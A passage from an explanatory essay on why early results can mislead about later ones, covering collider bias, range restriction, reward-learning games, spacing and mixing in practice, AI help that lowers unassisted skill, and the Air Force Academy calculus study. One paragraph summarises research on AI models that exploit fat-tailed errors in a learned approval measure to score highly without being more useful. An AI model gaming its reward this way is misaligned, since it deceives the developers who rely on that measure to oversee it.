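If ability and hours are unrelated, the covariance of the two scores is Var(*b*) − 2Var(*h*). When both *b* and *h* have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is −0.32, and raising the standard deviation of ability to 2 changes it to +0.32. Each employee faces the same trade-off in both cases, but in the second the differences in ability are large enough to hide it.

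A manager who sees the positive correlation may pay bonuses for early scores. If everyone responds by moving three hours from learning to preparation, every early score rises by 3 points and every late score falls by 6. The correlation stays at +0.32, so the manager still has reason to think that high early scores are a good sign. They do indicate who is able, but raising them this way does harm. The corresponding failure in medicine is called the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves an early measure that goes with better health but still leaves patients worse off.

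### Reversals that come from the sample

Crossing curves and competing uses of time produce real reversals, while other reversals exist only in the sample. When the real ones are strong enough to make the correlation between early and later performance negative, picking the early leader from the whole field will do worse on average than picking at random.

Imagine a field with 10,000 entrants, in which 100 people are stars early and 100 are stars late:

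| | Late star | Not a late star | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early star | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Not an early star | 90 | 9,810 | 9,900 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

One in ten early stars becomes a late star, compared with 90 of the 9,900 other people (0.9 per cent), so early stars are 11 times as likely to succeed later. Yet of the 190 people who were ever stars, 180 (95 per cent) were stars only early or only late. Both figures are correct, and a writer could use the second to suggest that early success is nearly worthless as a predictor of later success. A figure of this kind features in a dispute over elite careers. Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) report in *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* that junior and senior international athletes are nearly 90 per cent different people.

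Suppose a researcher studies only the 190 stars. In this sample, 10 per cent of the early stars are also late stars, compared with all of the others, because anyone who wasn't an early star had to be a late star to be included. The correlation between early and late stardom is +0.09 in the whole field but −0.9 in the sample. It would be negative in the sample even if 99 of the 100 early stars had become late stars. A recruiter who relied on the sample and hired 100 people who had not been early stars would get about one late star, whereas hiring the 100 early stars would get ten.

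*A Mechanism for Entanglement?* (2024), a paper on the philosophy of quantum physics, illustrates the same error with a college that admits people for academic or athletic excellence. Inside the college, the two talents have a strong negative correlation because the admission rule excludes everyone who has neither. Admission is a collider, which in statistics means a variable with two or more causes. Looking only at cases where a collider takes a certain value can create a correlation between unrelated causes. This is called collider bias, or Berkson's bias, after the Mayo Clinic physician and statistician who drew attention to it in the 1940s.

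Some well-known medical puzzles may have the same origin. *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables* (2016) mentions the "obesity paradox", in which obesity seems to protect people from death in studies that select participants by diabetes status. Obesity is one cause of diabetes, so diabetic patients who are not obese are more likely to have some other cause. That cause may be more dangerous than obesity, which would make the obese patients look safer.

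A sample can mislead even if it includes some unsuccessful people. If the researcher studies all 190 stars and a random 810 of the 9,810 other people, 10 per cent of the early stars are late stars, and so are 90 of the other 900 people in the sample. That is also 10 per cent, so the association disappears. It is negative if the sample includes fewer than 810 people who were never stars, and positive if it includes more.

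Losing people from a study can also do little damage. *Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale* (2023) gives a condition under which selection doesn't distort the association: a person's chance of inclusion must be the product of one number that depends on the early result and another that depends on the late result. Suppose a study loses half of those who weren't early stars and, separately, half of those who weren't late stars, so that it keeps only a quarter of the people who were neither. Early stars in the remaining sample are still ten times as likely as others to be late stars. The odds ratio, a measure of association that compares odds instead of probabilities, stays at 12.1, as in the full table.

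When selection distorts the association, a researcher who knows each person's chance of inclusion can correct the distortion by weighting. In the study of 1,000 people, giving each of the 810 ordinary people a weight of about 12 restores the original table. Weighting can't correct the study of 190 stars because it includes no ordinary people.

In practice, researchers have to estimate these chances from what they can observe. *The Load Management Paradox* (2026) applied such weights to injuries in the NBA, the American professional basketball league. Players have to be fit enough to play before they can build up a heavy workload, so heavy workloads can look safer than they are. The paper warns that flexible machine-learning models will learn this pattern and amplify it, because the pattern comes from the causal structure and not from a shortage of data. It describes its correction as partial,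 because game records don't fully show how fit a player was.

### Samples chosen by the late outcome alone

Many studies of success start with people who succeeded and look back at their early results. If early and late performance are jointly normal, meaning that their scatter plot forms the familiar elliptical cloud, this weakens the correlation but can't reverse it. Put both measures on a scale with a standard deviation of 1, and let their correlation be ρ. Selecting people with high late scores shrinks the variance of those scores from 1 to some smaller number *v*, and the correlation becomes

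ρ√*v* / √(ρ²*v* + 1 − ρ²).

Everything in this formula except the first ρ is positive, so the sign can't change. It can change when entry into the sample also depends on the early measure. The table shows what happens to a correlation of 0.5:

| People in the sample | Correlation between early and late scores |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.50 |
| Top 1 per cent on the late score | 0.18 |
| Top 1 per cent on the sum of both scores | −0.55 |

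A reader's comment on the essay *Why the tails come apart* gives an example of the last row. Mathematics and verbal scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, are positively correlated in the population but negatively correlated within a given school, because schools tend to admit students with similar total scores.

The second row matters too, because people easily mistake a weakened correlation for no correlation. *Right-Tail Range Restriction* describes how some researchers found no strong association between cognitive ability and skill among experts and concluded that ability plays no role in expertise. Critics replied that experts differ too little in ability for such a study to show whether ability matters. Small samples can also mislead. With a true correlation of 0.18 and only 25 elite performers, about one study in five will find a negative correlation by chance.

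Selecting people by late outcome creates false trade-offs between the causes of success. Suppose success is the sum of two unrelated and equally important qualities, such as fast early progress and breadth of knowledge. Among the most successful 1 per cent, the two have a correlation of −0.82, because people who started slowly needed unusual breadth to get into this group. A biographer who studied only these people might well conclude that a fast start prevents breadth, although neither quality affects the other.

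*Jumping to Conclusions* describes this pattern in volleyball and basketball players. Height and jumping ability are unrelated in the general population, but among players, taller ones jump less well, because people who are short and can't jump don't reach that level. *How causal perspectives can inform neuroscience data analysis* (2025) gives another example, attacking and defending skill among professional footballers. The preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* reports simulations in which studying only successful people creates misleading trade-offs and makes weak positive and weak negative effects look the same.

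The false trade-off doesn't always appear. *Quantifying the limits of human athletic performance* (2026) cites an analysis of elite decathletes that found positive correlations between all their events, even though these athletes reach the elite by their total score. The number of events helps explain this. If a study took the top 1 per cent by total score in a two-event sport, the events would need a correlation above 0.82 in the whole field to stay positively correlated in the sample. With ten equally correlated events, a correlation above 0.48 is enough, because strength in any of the other nine can offset a weakness in one.

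### Why the best early performer is seldom the best later

Even in a complete sample with a strong positive correlation between early and later performance, the person who scores highest early usually won't be the top performer later. *Why the tails come apart* explains this with a model in which two independent qualities contribute equally to success. Suppose the early score measures one of them. If ten people score 4 standard deviations above the mean, about 500 score around 3. On the second quality, the highest of the ten will typically be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of the 500 about 3. The best totals in the two groups are then about 5.5 and 6, so the top performer probably comes from the larger group.

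The average person in the group of ten still beats the average person in the group of 500, so the relationship between early and later performance has not reversed. Someone who has to bet on one person should still bet on the highest early score. The explanation doesn't require that being too good early harms later performance, though it may in some fields.

The same logic explains the low overlap among the 10,000 entrants. If early and late performance are jointly normal, a correlation of about 0.44 is enough to produce 10 people who are stars both times. Even at a very high correlation of 0.9, only about 54 of the 100 early stars would become late stars, and 63 per cent of all stars would be stars only once. The share of "different people" is therefore hard to interpret without converting it into a correlation or comparing it with chance. If early and late stardom were unrelated, we would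 expect only one person to be a star both times.

An extreme early result can also be real bad news when huge errors are more common than huge differences in true quality (errors have "fatter tails"). *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (2024) discusses this case. Suppose true quality averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Measurement error also has a standard deviation of 1 in 99 cases out of 100, but in the remaining case it has a standard deviation of 10, perhaps because of a recording mistake. An early result of 3 implies a true quality of about 1.5, and a result of 4 implies about 1.9. But a result of 5 implies only about 1.5, and a result of 6 implies about 0.3, because a result that high is much more likely to come from the rare, larger kind of error. Early results still correlate positively with true quality across the whole field, and they mislead only at the very top, where people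 look when they pick winners.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a related result for AI models trained to score well on a learned measure of human approval. Developers usually add a penalty for straying from the original model. If the measure's errors have fat tails, some models can reach arbitrarily high scores despite this penalty while being no more useful than the original. If the errors have thin tails, loosening the penalty brings arbitrarily large gains in usefulness. The approval measures the paper tested seemed to have thin-tailed errors.

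### Choosing with an inverted signal

An early score that is negatively correlated with the late score is still useful to an evaluator who knows the correlation is negative. If the two scores are jointly normal with a correlation of −0.5, the early leader in a randomly chosen pair finishes ahead one time in three. An evaluator who knows this picks the one who is behind and is right two times in three, as often as someone who picks the leader when the correlation is +0.5. An evaluator who wrongly assumes the correlation is positive does worse than a coin toss, and one who considers both signs equally likely gains nothing from the scores.

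More early scores won't show which sign is correct, since they can look the same either way. The evaluator needs cases in which both the early and the late result are known, but may not need many. With a correlation of +0.5 or −0.5, the majority among nine independent pairs gives the right sign about 86 per cent of the time, and the majority among 25 does so about 96 per cent of the time. The pairs have to come from the field in which the evaluator will choose. A recruiter who used pairs from the list of 190 stars would learn to avoid early stars, however many pairs they checked.

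## Laboratory experiments on choosing between short-term and long-term rewards

When researchers set the payoffs of a game, they know which policy earns the most and can measure how far players fall short of it. Laboratory games also largely rule out impatience as a reason for choosing short-term rewards. A typical session lasts about an hour, and players collect their winnings at the end, so someone who would rather have money today than next year has no reason to prefer a point on trial 20 to a point on trial 30. If players choose the option that pays more now but less overall, they have probably failed to learn how their choices affect later payoffs.

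### Farming on Mars

Gureckis and Love (2009) studied this failure in *Short-term gains, long-term pains*, using the two oxygen-making robots described earlier. With the payoffs that Zaval and Gureckis later used, each long-term choice gives up 10 points immediately and adds about 70 over the next nine trials. A player who always picks the long-term robot eventually earns 100 points a trial, compared with 40 for one who always picks the other.

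In Gureckis and Love's experiments, players who saw a row of ten lights showing the task's hidden state found the better policy more often than players without the lights. The lights changed neither the payoffs nor the waiting time, so they should not have helped people who didn't care about later trials. They helped most when players could apply what they had learned in one state to the next. A player who sees output rise as the light moves from the third position to the fourth and fifth can guess what will happen at the tenth without having reached it.

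The follow-up *Learning in noise* (Gureckis and Love, 2009) added noise to the payoffs and to the lights that indicated the state. Noise in the lights badly impaired learning, while noise in the payoffs sometimes improved it by prompting players to explore. This fits the idea that players' main difficulty is seeing the state clearly. They can average a misread payoff with others, but if they misread the state, they credit the payoff to the wrong state.

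Zaval and Gureckis then tested whether a partial view of the state was enough. In their experiment, 180 New York University students each played 500 trials with no lights, two lights, five lights or ten. With two lights, each light covered five of the ten states. With five lights, the lights formed a circle, and the active light went round it twice as a player moved from the worst state to the best, so the same light came on when the short-term robot gave 40 points and when it gave about 79.

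Players with ten lights chose the long-term robot significantly more often than players with two or five. Only the five-light group did not choose it reliably more than half the time. Players with two lights spent much of the game in the middle states, which suggests that they kept alternating between the robots. An even split earns about 70 points a trial, so these players were well above the worst result and had no obvious sign that they could earn 100.

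Surprisingly, players with no lights did almost as well as players with ten. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), although earlier experiments had found a clear advantage for a full set of lights. Zaval and Gureckis don't report a direct comparison of no lights with five, so it is unclear whether the ambiguous lights hurt performance or just didn't help.

A second experiment, with 40 students, compared the circle that the light went round twice with one it went round once. The average share of long-term choices was nearly the same, at 52 and 54 per cent. But when the light went round twice, some players hovered at the sixth state, where the light returned to its starting position. They seem to have been trying to keep it away from a position they associated with the lowest payoffs, although payoffs at that point were nearly double the lowest.

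Zaval and Gureckis argue that players with lights were not just playing with the display, because the instructions told everyone to maximise oxygen and a bonus of $2 to $5 depended on it. The hovering players also seem to have used the light as a guide to payoffs, which they would be unlikely to do if they were ignoring the points.

### True information that makes choices worse

Seeing the payoff of the option not chosen can correct the hot stove effect, but in theory it shouldn't help when the short-term option gives more points on every trial. Otto and Love (2010), in *You don’t want to know what you’re missing*, found that it does serious harm. In their task, the short-term option gave 20 points more than the long-term option, but each long-term choice added 7 points to each of the next ten payoffs. Seventy-eight students at the University of Texas, divided into three equal groups, each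 played 250 trials. One group saw only the payoff of the option they chose. The second also saw the true payoff of the other option. The third saw a false payoff for the other option, which always made the long-term option look 5 points better than the short-term one.

| Information about the unchosen option | Long-term choices | Share of maximum points earned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 67% |
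| True | 21% | 51% |
| False | 90% | 93% |

Of the players who saw true figures, 19 per cent tried the long-term option once and never returned to it. Nobody in the other two groups did this. The result looks like the hot stove effect, but these players had complete and accurate information about both payoffs on every trial.

Otto and Love included the false figures to check whether an extra number on the screen merely confused people, and it clearly didn't. But the 90 per cent score is no evidence that these players understood the long run, since anyone who chose the larger of the two numbers would have earned it. A meliorating learner, who always moves towards the option that seems to give the larger reward now, would do badly with the true display and well with the false one, much as the students did. Otto and Love reproduced the results of all three groups with a single reward-learning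 model, without assuming a separate impulsive system triggered by temptation.

### Hints, comparisons and visible costs

*Individuals’ insight into intrapersonal externalities* (Stillwell and Tunney, 2012) reviews several attempts to improve players' choices by helping them understand the payoffs. Herrnstein's group gave players a fairly explicit hint about how to earn the most, and their choices improved briefly before falling back. Another team gave a similar hint and saw no improvement. In 2002, Richard Tunney and David Shanks got players to overcome the habit of favoring short-term rewards by regularly showing them how their results compared with the best possible result and giving them about 1,000 trials.

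Stillwell and Tunney tried to make it easier to see how short-term choices reduced later rewards. The short-term button always gave 10 points and the long-term button 5, but recent short-term choices made game time run out up to three times as fast. The screen showed points gained and game time lost in separate boxes. In each session, always pressing the long-term button earned 750 points, while always pressing the short-term button earned 530. The best policy, worth 765, was to switch to the short-term button near the end, when there was little time left to lose. In an earlier experiment with this design, people had learned to choose well much sooner than in the usual version.

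Forty-nine students and staff at Nottingham University played eight sessions of the game. They averaged about 5,020 points in total. The maximum was 6,120, and pressing only the short-term button earned 4,240. Average scores were almost the same for people paid by the point (5,021) and people guaranteed £4 (5,026). However, the group with guaranteed pay became better at describing how the game worked, perhaps because they explored more.

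Between sessions, Stillwell and Tunney asked players to predict the results of various choices. The best players knew that one button made each turn take more game time and the other made it take less, but they still made systematic errors when the exact history of ten choices mattered. So a player can find a good policy without knowing the full rule, as long as they notice which way each choice moves the state. The lights on Mars gave players the same kind of information.

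*When Things Get Worse before they Get Better* (Otto, Markman and colleagues, 2009) used a task in which the better option pays less and less as people choose it more, and only later pays the most. Players tend to get stuck choosing it about 30 per cent of the time, because at that point both options pay the same. In the experiment, 40 students played 250 trials for a raffle ticket. Some were trying to win the ticket and others to avoid losing it, and the game either added points or took them away.

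Students chose the better option more often when the two framings matched. They chose it 59 per cent of the time when they had a ticket to win and points to gain, and 52 per cent when they had a ticket to keep and points to lose. When the framings clashed, they chose it 39 and 33 per cent of the time. Otto and colleagues think a matching frame makes people react less to a temporary drop. Each group had about ten students, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Even the most successful group finished an average of 40 points short of the score required for the ticket.

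### The Iowa Gambling Task

Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues introduced the best-known task of this kind in 1994. Players draw 100 cards from four decks. Every card in two of the decks wins $100, and every card in the other two wins $50, but some cards also carry a fine. Over ten cards, the fines total $1,250 in the $100 decks and $250 in the $50 decks, so the $100 decks lose $250 overall and the $50 decks gain $250. Healthy players tended to move towards the $50 decks. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, kept choosing the $100 decks, and the researchers concluded that these patients were insensitive to future consequences.

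The structure of the decks allows other explanations. A fine comes on the same card as a win, and the player's choices never change what a deck contains, so the task has no delayed payoffs like those on Mars. A player only has to average the results of each deck. The order of the cards makes this harder, because one of the $100 decks has no fine until its ninth card. Someone who has drawn eight cards from it is $800 ahead and has good reason to think it is the best deck. To do well, they must then give up a preference that the early evidence supported.

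Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah later reordered the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at first. Patients with ventromedial damage then chose about as well as healthy people. This suggests that the patients have trouble reversing what they have learned, and that they may care about the future as much as other people do.

The decks also differ in how often they impose fines. One bad deck and one good deck have a fine on only one card in ten, while the other two have fines on five in ten, so a player who wants to avoid frequent fines may settle on a bad deck. The bad decks also vary more from card to card, so a player who enjoys risk could get the same poor score. Researchers have also disputed the idea that hunches guide players before they understand the task. Stillwell and Tunney cite a 2004 study in which players could explicitly report how it worked.

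### Stopping before the evidence is in

Accurate information about the unchosen option hurt Otto and Love's players, but it can help people in a market. In *Sell in May and Go Away?*, Frey, Rieskamp and Hertwig gave people 48 shares, 16 in each of three imaginary markets. In this Sequential Investment Task, each share lasted one virtual day, and players could sell it at any of 16 moments. Prices tended to rise and then fall in the simpler markets, and rose and fell twice in the harder ones, with one peak higher than the other. Some players saw prices only until they sold, while others also saw prices for the rest of the day.

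A player who always sells at the first peak never finds out that the second is higher. In two experiments, only players who saw the whole day's prices came consistently close to the best time to sell. Frey and his co-authors had reason to think people would explore enough to find the second peak, because waiting risks little in this task. Prices change gradually, whereas in the similar and better-known balloon task a player who pumps too far loses everything.

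The way payoffs arise in these two tasks can explain why extra information had opposite effects. A share price doesn't depend on when the player sold the last share, so the rest of the day's prices show what waiting would have earned. In the Mars task, the payoff shown for the unchosen robot doesn't include how choosing it would affect later trials. To judge whether more feedback will help, a learner first needs to know whether their own choices change the payoffs.

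People may also stop sampling early because someone else could choose first. In *Decisions from experience*, Frey (2020) had 277 people draw free samples from two options before making a choice that counted. In the kind environment, the options' typical payoffs and long-run averages both differed by 2 points. In the wicked ones, the typical payoffs still differed by 2, but one option also had occasional extreme payoffs, which made the long-run averages differ by 40. Small samples usually don't include these extreme payoffs and make the worse option look better.

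People who searched alone took 14 samples on average and adjusted little to the environment. They chose well in the kind environment and in a moderately wicked one, where extreme payoffs came up 40 per cent of the time, but somewhat less well when those payoffs came up only 20 per cent of the time. People with a competitor took only 4 samples on average in every environment and made worse choices overall.

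Small samples often miss rare, extreme payoffs. If a player divides 4 samples evenly between two options, they draw twice from the one with extreme payoffs. If these payoffs have a 20 per cent chance of appearing on each draw, both draws miss them 64 per cent of the time. With 14 samples, the chance of missing them falls to 21 per cent, or to 3 per cent if they are twice as common.

Searching quickly can be reasonable, since a rival may take the better option while a careful player is still sampling. Frey mentions an earlier experiment in which competitors typically took a single sample, and the player who chose first still got the better option in 58 per cent of trials. But that experiment used a kind environment, where small samples are a fair guide.

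Frey's use of the word "wicked" is also debatable. Each sample is an unbiased random draw, so the error shrinks as samples accumulate. In the 2015 scheme of Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, this looks like a very noisy kind environment. Frey puts it closer to their case of missing outcomes, because the few samples people take tend to leave out the rare payoffs. Either way, the remedy is to take more samples, but doing so is a disadvantage when people compete.

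### Harsh scores and lucky wins

Learners can also go wrong when feedback is complete and accurate but sounds like bad news. Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues (1991), in *Learning From Feedback*, studied how harshly a task should punish errors. On each trial, players saw a number, *W*, and had to answer with another number. The correct answer was 20*W* − 1,020, plus random error, but players were never shown it. They saw only a score:

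500 − *a* × (error)².

A larger *a* makes the scoring harsher. If a player's error falls from 100 to 50, the score rises from 400 to 475 when *a* is 0.01, and from −4,500 to −750 when *a* is 0.5. The harsher rule makes the improvement much easier to see, but a player who sees a score of −750 may still conclude that their method has failed and drop it.

Across five experiments, players did best when the scoring was neither very lenient nor very harsh. Some strictness is necessary because if *a*, which sets how strict the scoring is, were zero, every answer would score 500 and nobody could learn anything. Incentives improved performance when scoring was lenient but not when it was harsh. Once the discouraging side of harsh scoring was removed, stricter scoring improved performance. This supports the researchers' explanation that people need sensitive feedback but tend to abandon a good strategy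 when most of their scores look bad.

Incentives can also make people abandon a good rule to seek a perfect one. Hogarth and his co-authors cite a 1986 experiment in which Hal Arkes, Robyn Dawes and Caryn Christensen gave people a rule that would be right 70 per cent of the time. People with incentives were more willing to drop the rule and did worse than those without. In both cases, a trial-and-error learner gets true feedback but judges it against the wrong standard. A player who compared −750 with their own earlier scores, or 70 per cent with the best anyone could achieve, would have carried on.

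Bad luck and misleading success don't always cause lasting harm. The strongest evidence for this comes from *Learning in the Repeated Secretary Problem*, in which players who won their first game despite a mistake had caught up by the fifth. In the experiment, 6,537 people played 48,336 games online. Each game had 7 or 15 boxes with different amounts of money, and a player won only by stopping right after opening the box with the most. Nobody told players how large the amounts could be. With 7 boxes, a perfect player who knows the distribution of amounts wins about 62 per cent of games, compared with 41 per cent for one who knows nothing about it. After a few games, players' rules for when to stop were close to the best possible.

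These players got unusually good feedback for a game that can be won by luck. After each game, the website opened all the boxes and showed where the largest amount was, so even a lucky winner learned something about the amounts to expect. The distribution also stayed the same from game to game, and stopping too early in one game did not affect the boxes in the next. People who gave up after a game or two dropped out of the later comparisons, which may have raised the average. Even so, the recovery is what one would expect in a noisy but kind environment. It gives no reason to expect the same in the Mars task, where further trials keep repeating the same misleading comparison.

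### Simulated experience

If people learn well from complete and representative experience, researchers can try to provide it through simulation. Robin Hogarth and Emre Soyer tested this in 2011 with programs that let people watch simulated outcomes one at a time. For example, someone who can't calculate the chance that two people in a group of 23 share a birthday can have the program simulate many such groups and count how often it happens. The answer will be about half the time.

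In the first experiment, people with different amounts of statistical training answered seven well-known probability problems, with and without this kind of simulation. In the second, people used the results of a statistical analysis to judge possible investments. Even people with little training gave accurate answers after watching simulated outcomes, and many participants preferred simulations to a description.

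Simulation requires a program that matches the target setting. Such a program is easy to write for the birthday problem because everyone agrees on the rules. A company that simulates cutting maintenance has to assume how long machines last without it, and a wrong assumption would give managers plenty of vivid but misleading experience. Hogarth and Soyer tested judgments of probability, so their results don't show that people would resist a tempting short-term payoff. But a simulation could let a player in the Mars task run 500 trials of each policy and see within minutes that one earns 100 points a trial and the other 40.

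### From an hour to several years

Random assignment makes it easier to identify causes in these experiments than in records of real careers or companies. Otto and Love's students chose the long-term option 49 per cent of the time without extra information and 21 per cent with it, and the information caused the difference. These percentages apply only to the game. They depend on how many points separate the options, how many past choices count and, according to an experiment cited by Otto, Markman and colleagues, how long players wait between choices.

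*Cognitive mechanisms of learning in sequential decision-making under uncertainty* lists other ways real decisions differ from laboratory ones. Feedback is rarely immediate, consequences often last a long time, rewards are hard to measure, and people may have to discover what their options are. Most of these differences should make learning harder outside the laboratory. In Otto and Love's game, a long-term choice makes up for its smaller immediate reward within three further trials, which take a few seconds. An exercise programme or an investment in training may take months to produce a net benefit, and many other things will have changed by then.

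People outside the laboratory also have help that the experiments deliberately remove. A beginner at running has heard that it gets easier and knows something about why, whereas the buttons in these games have no meaning and the players can't ask anyone who has played before. Without such help, learning outside the laboratory would be very slow. Tunney and Shanks's players needed about 1,000 trials and regular comparisons with the best possible result, and a manager who makes one such decision a month would take 83 years to make 1,000.

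## Experiments on practice and teaching

The laboratory games last about an hour, so they provide little evidence about whether people retain a lesson until they need it. In experiments on practice, researchers can test this by bringing people back days or weeks later. The practice score is then an early measure, and the delayed test score is closer to the outcome that matters.

### Performance and learning

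In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) distinguish between performance and learning, which teachers often treat as the same thing. Performance is what people can do during practice or just after it. Learning is a relatively permanent change that shows up in what they remember later and can use in new situations.

Learning can happen without any improvement in performance. In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and a third found none until day 11. Up to that day, the third group made as many errors as the rats that never got food. Once food appeared, its errors quickly fell to the level of the rats that had always been fed, so it must have been learning the maze all along. In a 1969 ladder-climbing experiment, people who got little rest climbed fewer rungs during training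 than people who rested more, but they caught up on a later test, so their training scores reflected tiredness as well as skill.

Robert Bjork and Elizabeth Bjork proposed an explanation in 1992. In their theory, every memory has a storage strength, which is how firmly a person has learned it, and a retrieval strength, which is how easily it comes to mind now. A hotel guest's room number has high retrieval strength and low storage strength, while a childhood telephone number may have the reverse. Current performance depends only on retrieval strength, which fades without use. Storage strength doesn't fade, and practice adds most to it when retrieval strength has dropped and the person has to work to remember.

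The theory predicts that performance during practice can be highest when people are learning the least. Someone who repeats a fact ten times in a row retrieves it easily each time but gains little storage strength. Nobody can observe storage strength until a later test, however, so a teacher can't use the theory to decide in advance how much time to leave between repetitions.

### Spacing, mixing and self-testing

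Three experiments from 2006 and 2007 illustrate how early performance can mislead about long-run performance. Doug Rohrer and Kelli Taylor had college students work through ten mathematics problems of one kind, either in one sitting or in two sittings a week apart. In a second experiment, they taught students to find the volumes of four unusual solids. Some students practised one solid at a time, and others practised all four in mixed order. In the third, Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students either read a passage repeatedly or read it once and then try several times to recall it.

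| Comparison | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| One sitting or two (tests after 1 and 4 weeks) | 75% or 70% | 32% or 64% |
| One kind at a time or mixed (practice, then a test after 1 week) | 89% or 60% | 20% or 63% |
| Rereading or recalling (tests after 5 minutes and 1 week) | 83% or 71% | 40% or 61% |

The easier method comes first in each pair. It did better than the harder method early on and worse later in all three experiments, although its 5-point early lead in the first experiment was too small to mean much.

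Mixing produces the largest reversal, and the two-settings framework explains why. Students who practise one solid at a time know which formula to use before they read the problem. On the test they have to choose the formula themselves, which they have never practised. Their practice scores accurately measure an easier task than the test.

Spaced practice can also look worse because of how people measure progress. In a 1978 study for the British postal service, Alan Baddeley and D. J. A. Longman trained postal workers to type postcodes on a new keyboard. Those who practised for one hour a day learned as much in 55 hours as those who practised for four hours a day learned in 80, but they took 55 days instead of 20. The one-hour group was the least satisfied with its training, perhaps because its members compared their progress by days rather than hours of practice.

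People often prefer the less effective study method even after trying both. In 2008, Nate Kornell and Robert Bjork showed people paintings by 12 artists. They presented six of the artists in blocks, one artist at a time, and mixed the paintings by the other six together. On a test of who had painted some new pictures, about four in five people did better on the artists they had studied in mixed order. After the test, about the same share said that blocks had worked at least as well. Nobody had told them their scores for each method, so they had little to judge by except how easy the studying had felt.

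### How general the benefit is

Recent reviews find that spacing and mixing usually help, though by less than the most famous experiments suggest. *Similarity matters* (2019) combined 59 studies of mixing and found an average benefit of 0.42 standard deviations. The benefit was larger for paintings and small for mathematics. *The Distributed Practice Effect on Classroom Learning* (Mawson and Kang, 2025) found a moderate benefit from spacing across 31 classroom results. *A Meta-analytic Review of the Effectiveness of Spacing and Retrieval Practice* (Murray, Horner and Göbel, 2025) found a small to medium benefit from spacing in mathematics.

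The small average for mathematics may understate the benefit of mixing problems in schools. In 2020, Rohrer and his colleagues reported a randomised trial in 54 mathematics classrooms. Students whose assignments mixed different kinds of problem scored 61 per cent on a surprise test a month later, compared with 38 per cent for students with blocked assignments.

Early scores mislead only if the method with better later results looks worse during practice, and often it doesn't. In pooled results from 36 studies in sport and physical education, people improved by about 28 per cent during training whether they practised skills in blocks or in mixed order. Mixed practice led to better retention, but only 37 of the 183 outcomes fitted the expected paradox, in which mixed practice looks worse during training and better on the later test. A coach who compared the two methods by early progress would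 usually have seen no difference, so the comparison would have been uninformative but not misleading.

### When a difficulty only hinders

Robert Bjork calls spacing, mixing and self-testing "desirable difficulties". A difficulty helps when learners can overcome it with effort and that effort resembles what they will have to do later. Mixed problems don't help a beginner who can't yet solve any of them, and a noisy room makes studying harder without exercising anything the student will need.

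Mixing should therefore help most when people have to tell similar things apart, such as the styles of two painters. The results in *Similarity matters* fit this prediction. In studies that used words, people learned better from blocks than from mixing.

Easier practice can also lead to better long-run performance. *A Grain of Truth in the Grain Size Effect* compares taking one large practice test at the end of studying with taking a small test after each part. Students recall more on the small tests because they have just studied the material. Across 19 studies, students who took the small tests also scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on the final assessment. The last of the paper's own experiments suggests that this was partly because they had recalled more during practice. A student who distrusted high practice scores would therefore have chosen the less effective schedule.

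### Help that goes away

Practice scores are especially misleading when learners have help they won't have later. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Those who could freely use GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 48 per cent higher on practice problems than students without it. On a later exam without AI, they scored 17 per cent lower than that comparison group.

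Bastani and colleagues also tested a tutor that used the same model but gave hints instead of answers. It raised practice scores even more, by 127 per cent, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that it largely avoided the harm. The size of the early gain therefore did not predict the later loss, which depended on whether students still did the thinking.

Adults can show the same loss within a single session. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems, and about half, chosen at random, could ask an AI for the answers. When they later worked without the AI, they did worse than the others and gave up sooner. But *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites an experiment in which assistance helped immediately and caused no detectable loss of skill afterwards.

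A high early score with help can predict a low score without it, even when the help does no harm on average. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a board game with AI help and then without it. On average, they did about as well alone as a comparison group. But among the 97 people who had help, scores with and without the AI had a correlation of −0.31. Perhaps the weaker players copied more of the AI's moves, so their assisted scores mostly measured the AI's skill. If so, the negative correlation reflects who relied on the AI and doesn't prove that relying on it made them worse.

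### Random assignment at the Air Force Academy

Teachers see how their students do at the end of term, but rarely how they do in later courses. Comparing the two is usually hard for researchers because good students may seek out certain teachers, teachers may grade differently, and students who did badly may never take the later course.

The United States Air Force Academy avoids all three. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) uses records of 10,534 students who attended the academy between 2000 and 2007. The academy assigns students to sections of its compulsory courses at random, except that it spreads women and recruited athletes evenly. Everyone in introductory calculus follows the same syllabus and sits the same exam. The professors divide the marking by question, so one grades question 1 for all students, another grades question 2, and so on. Students must then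 take courses that build on calculus, including several in engineering, even if they plan to study the humanities.

Carrell and West estimated how much each calculus professor raised students' scores in calculus and in the follow-on courses. To check that students were randomly assigned to professors, they tested whether professors of follow-on courses appeared to affect their students' earlier calculus scores. Since this is impossible, an apparent effect would have meant that the assignment wasn't random, but they found none.

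They then divided the later effect into two parts:

later effect = *p* × early effect + *d*.

Here *p* is persistence, the share of the early effect that carries over into later courses. If a professor raises calculus scores by 10 points and *p* is 0.3, students keep 3 of those points. *d* is anything else a professor adds to later scores that the calculus exam doesn't measure. Carrell and West give the example of "deep learning", meaning a real understanding of the mathematics, but *d* would also include better study habits.

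By definition, *d* is uncorrelated with the early effect, so the covariance of the two effects equals *p* times the variance of the early effect. The estimated covariance is −0.0004 and the variance is 0.0028, which makes *p* about −0.14. Carrell and West cite studies of school teachers in which 20 to 50 per cent of the early effect lasted into the next year. Here the early benefit appears to have turned into a slight harm rather than only fading.

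### How negative the relationship is

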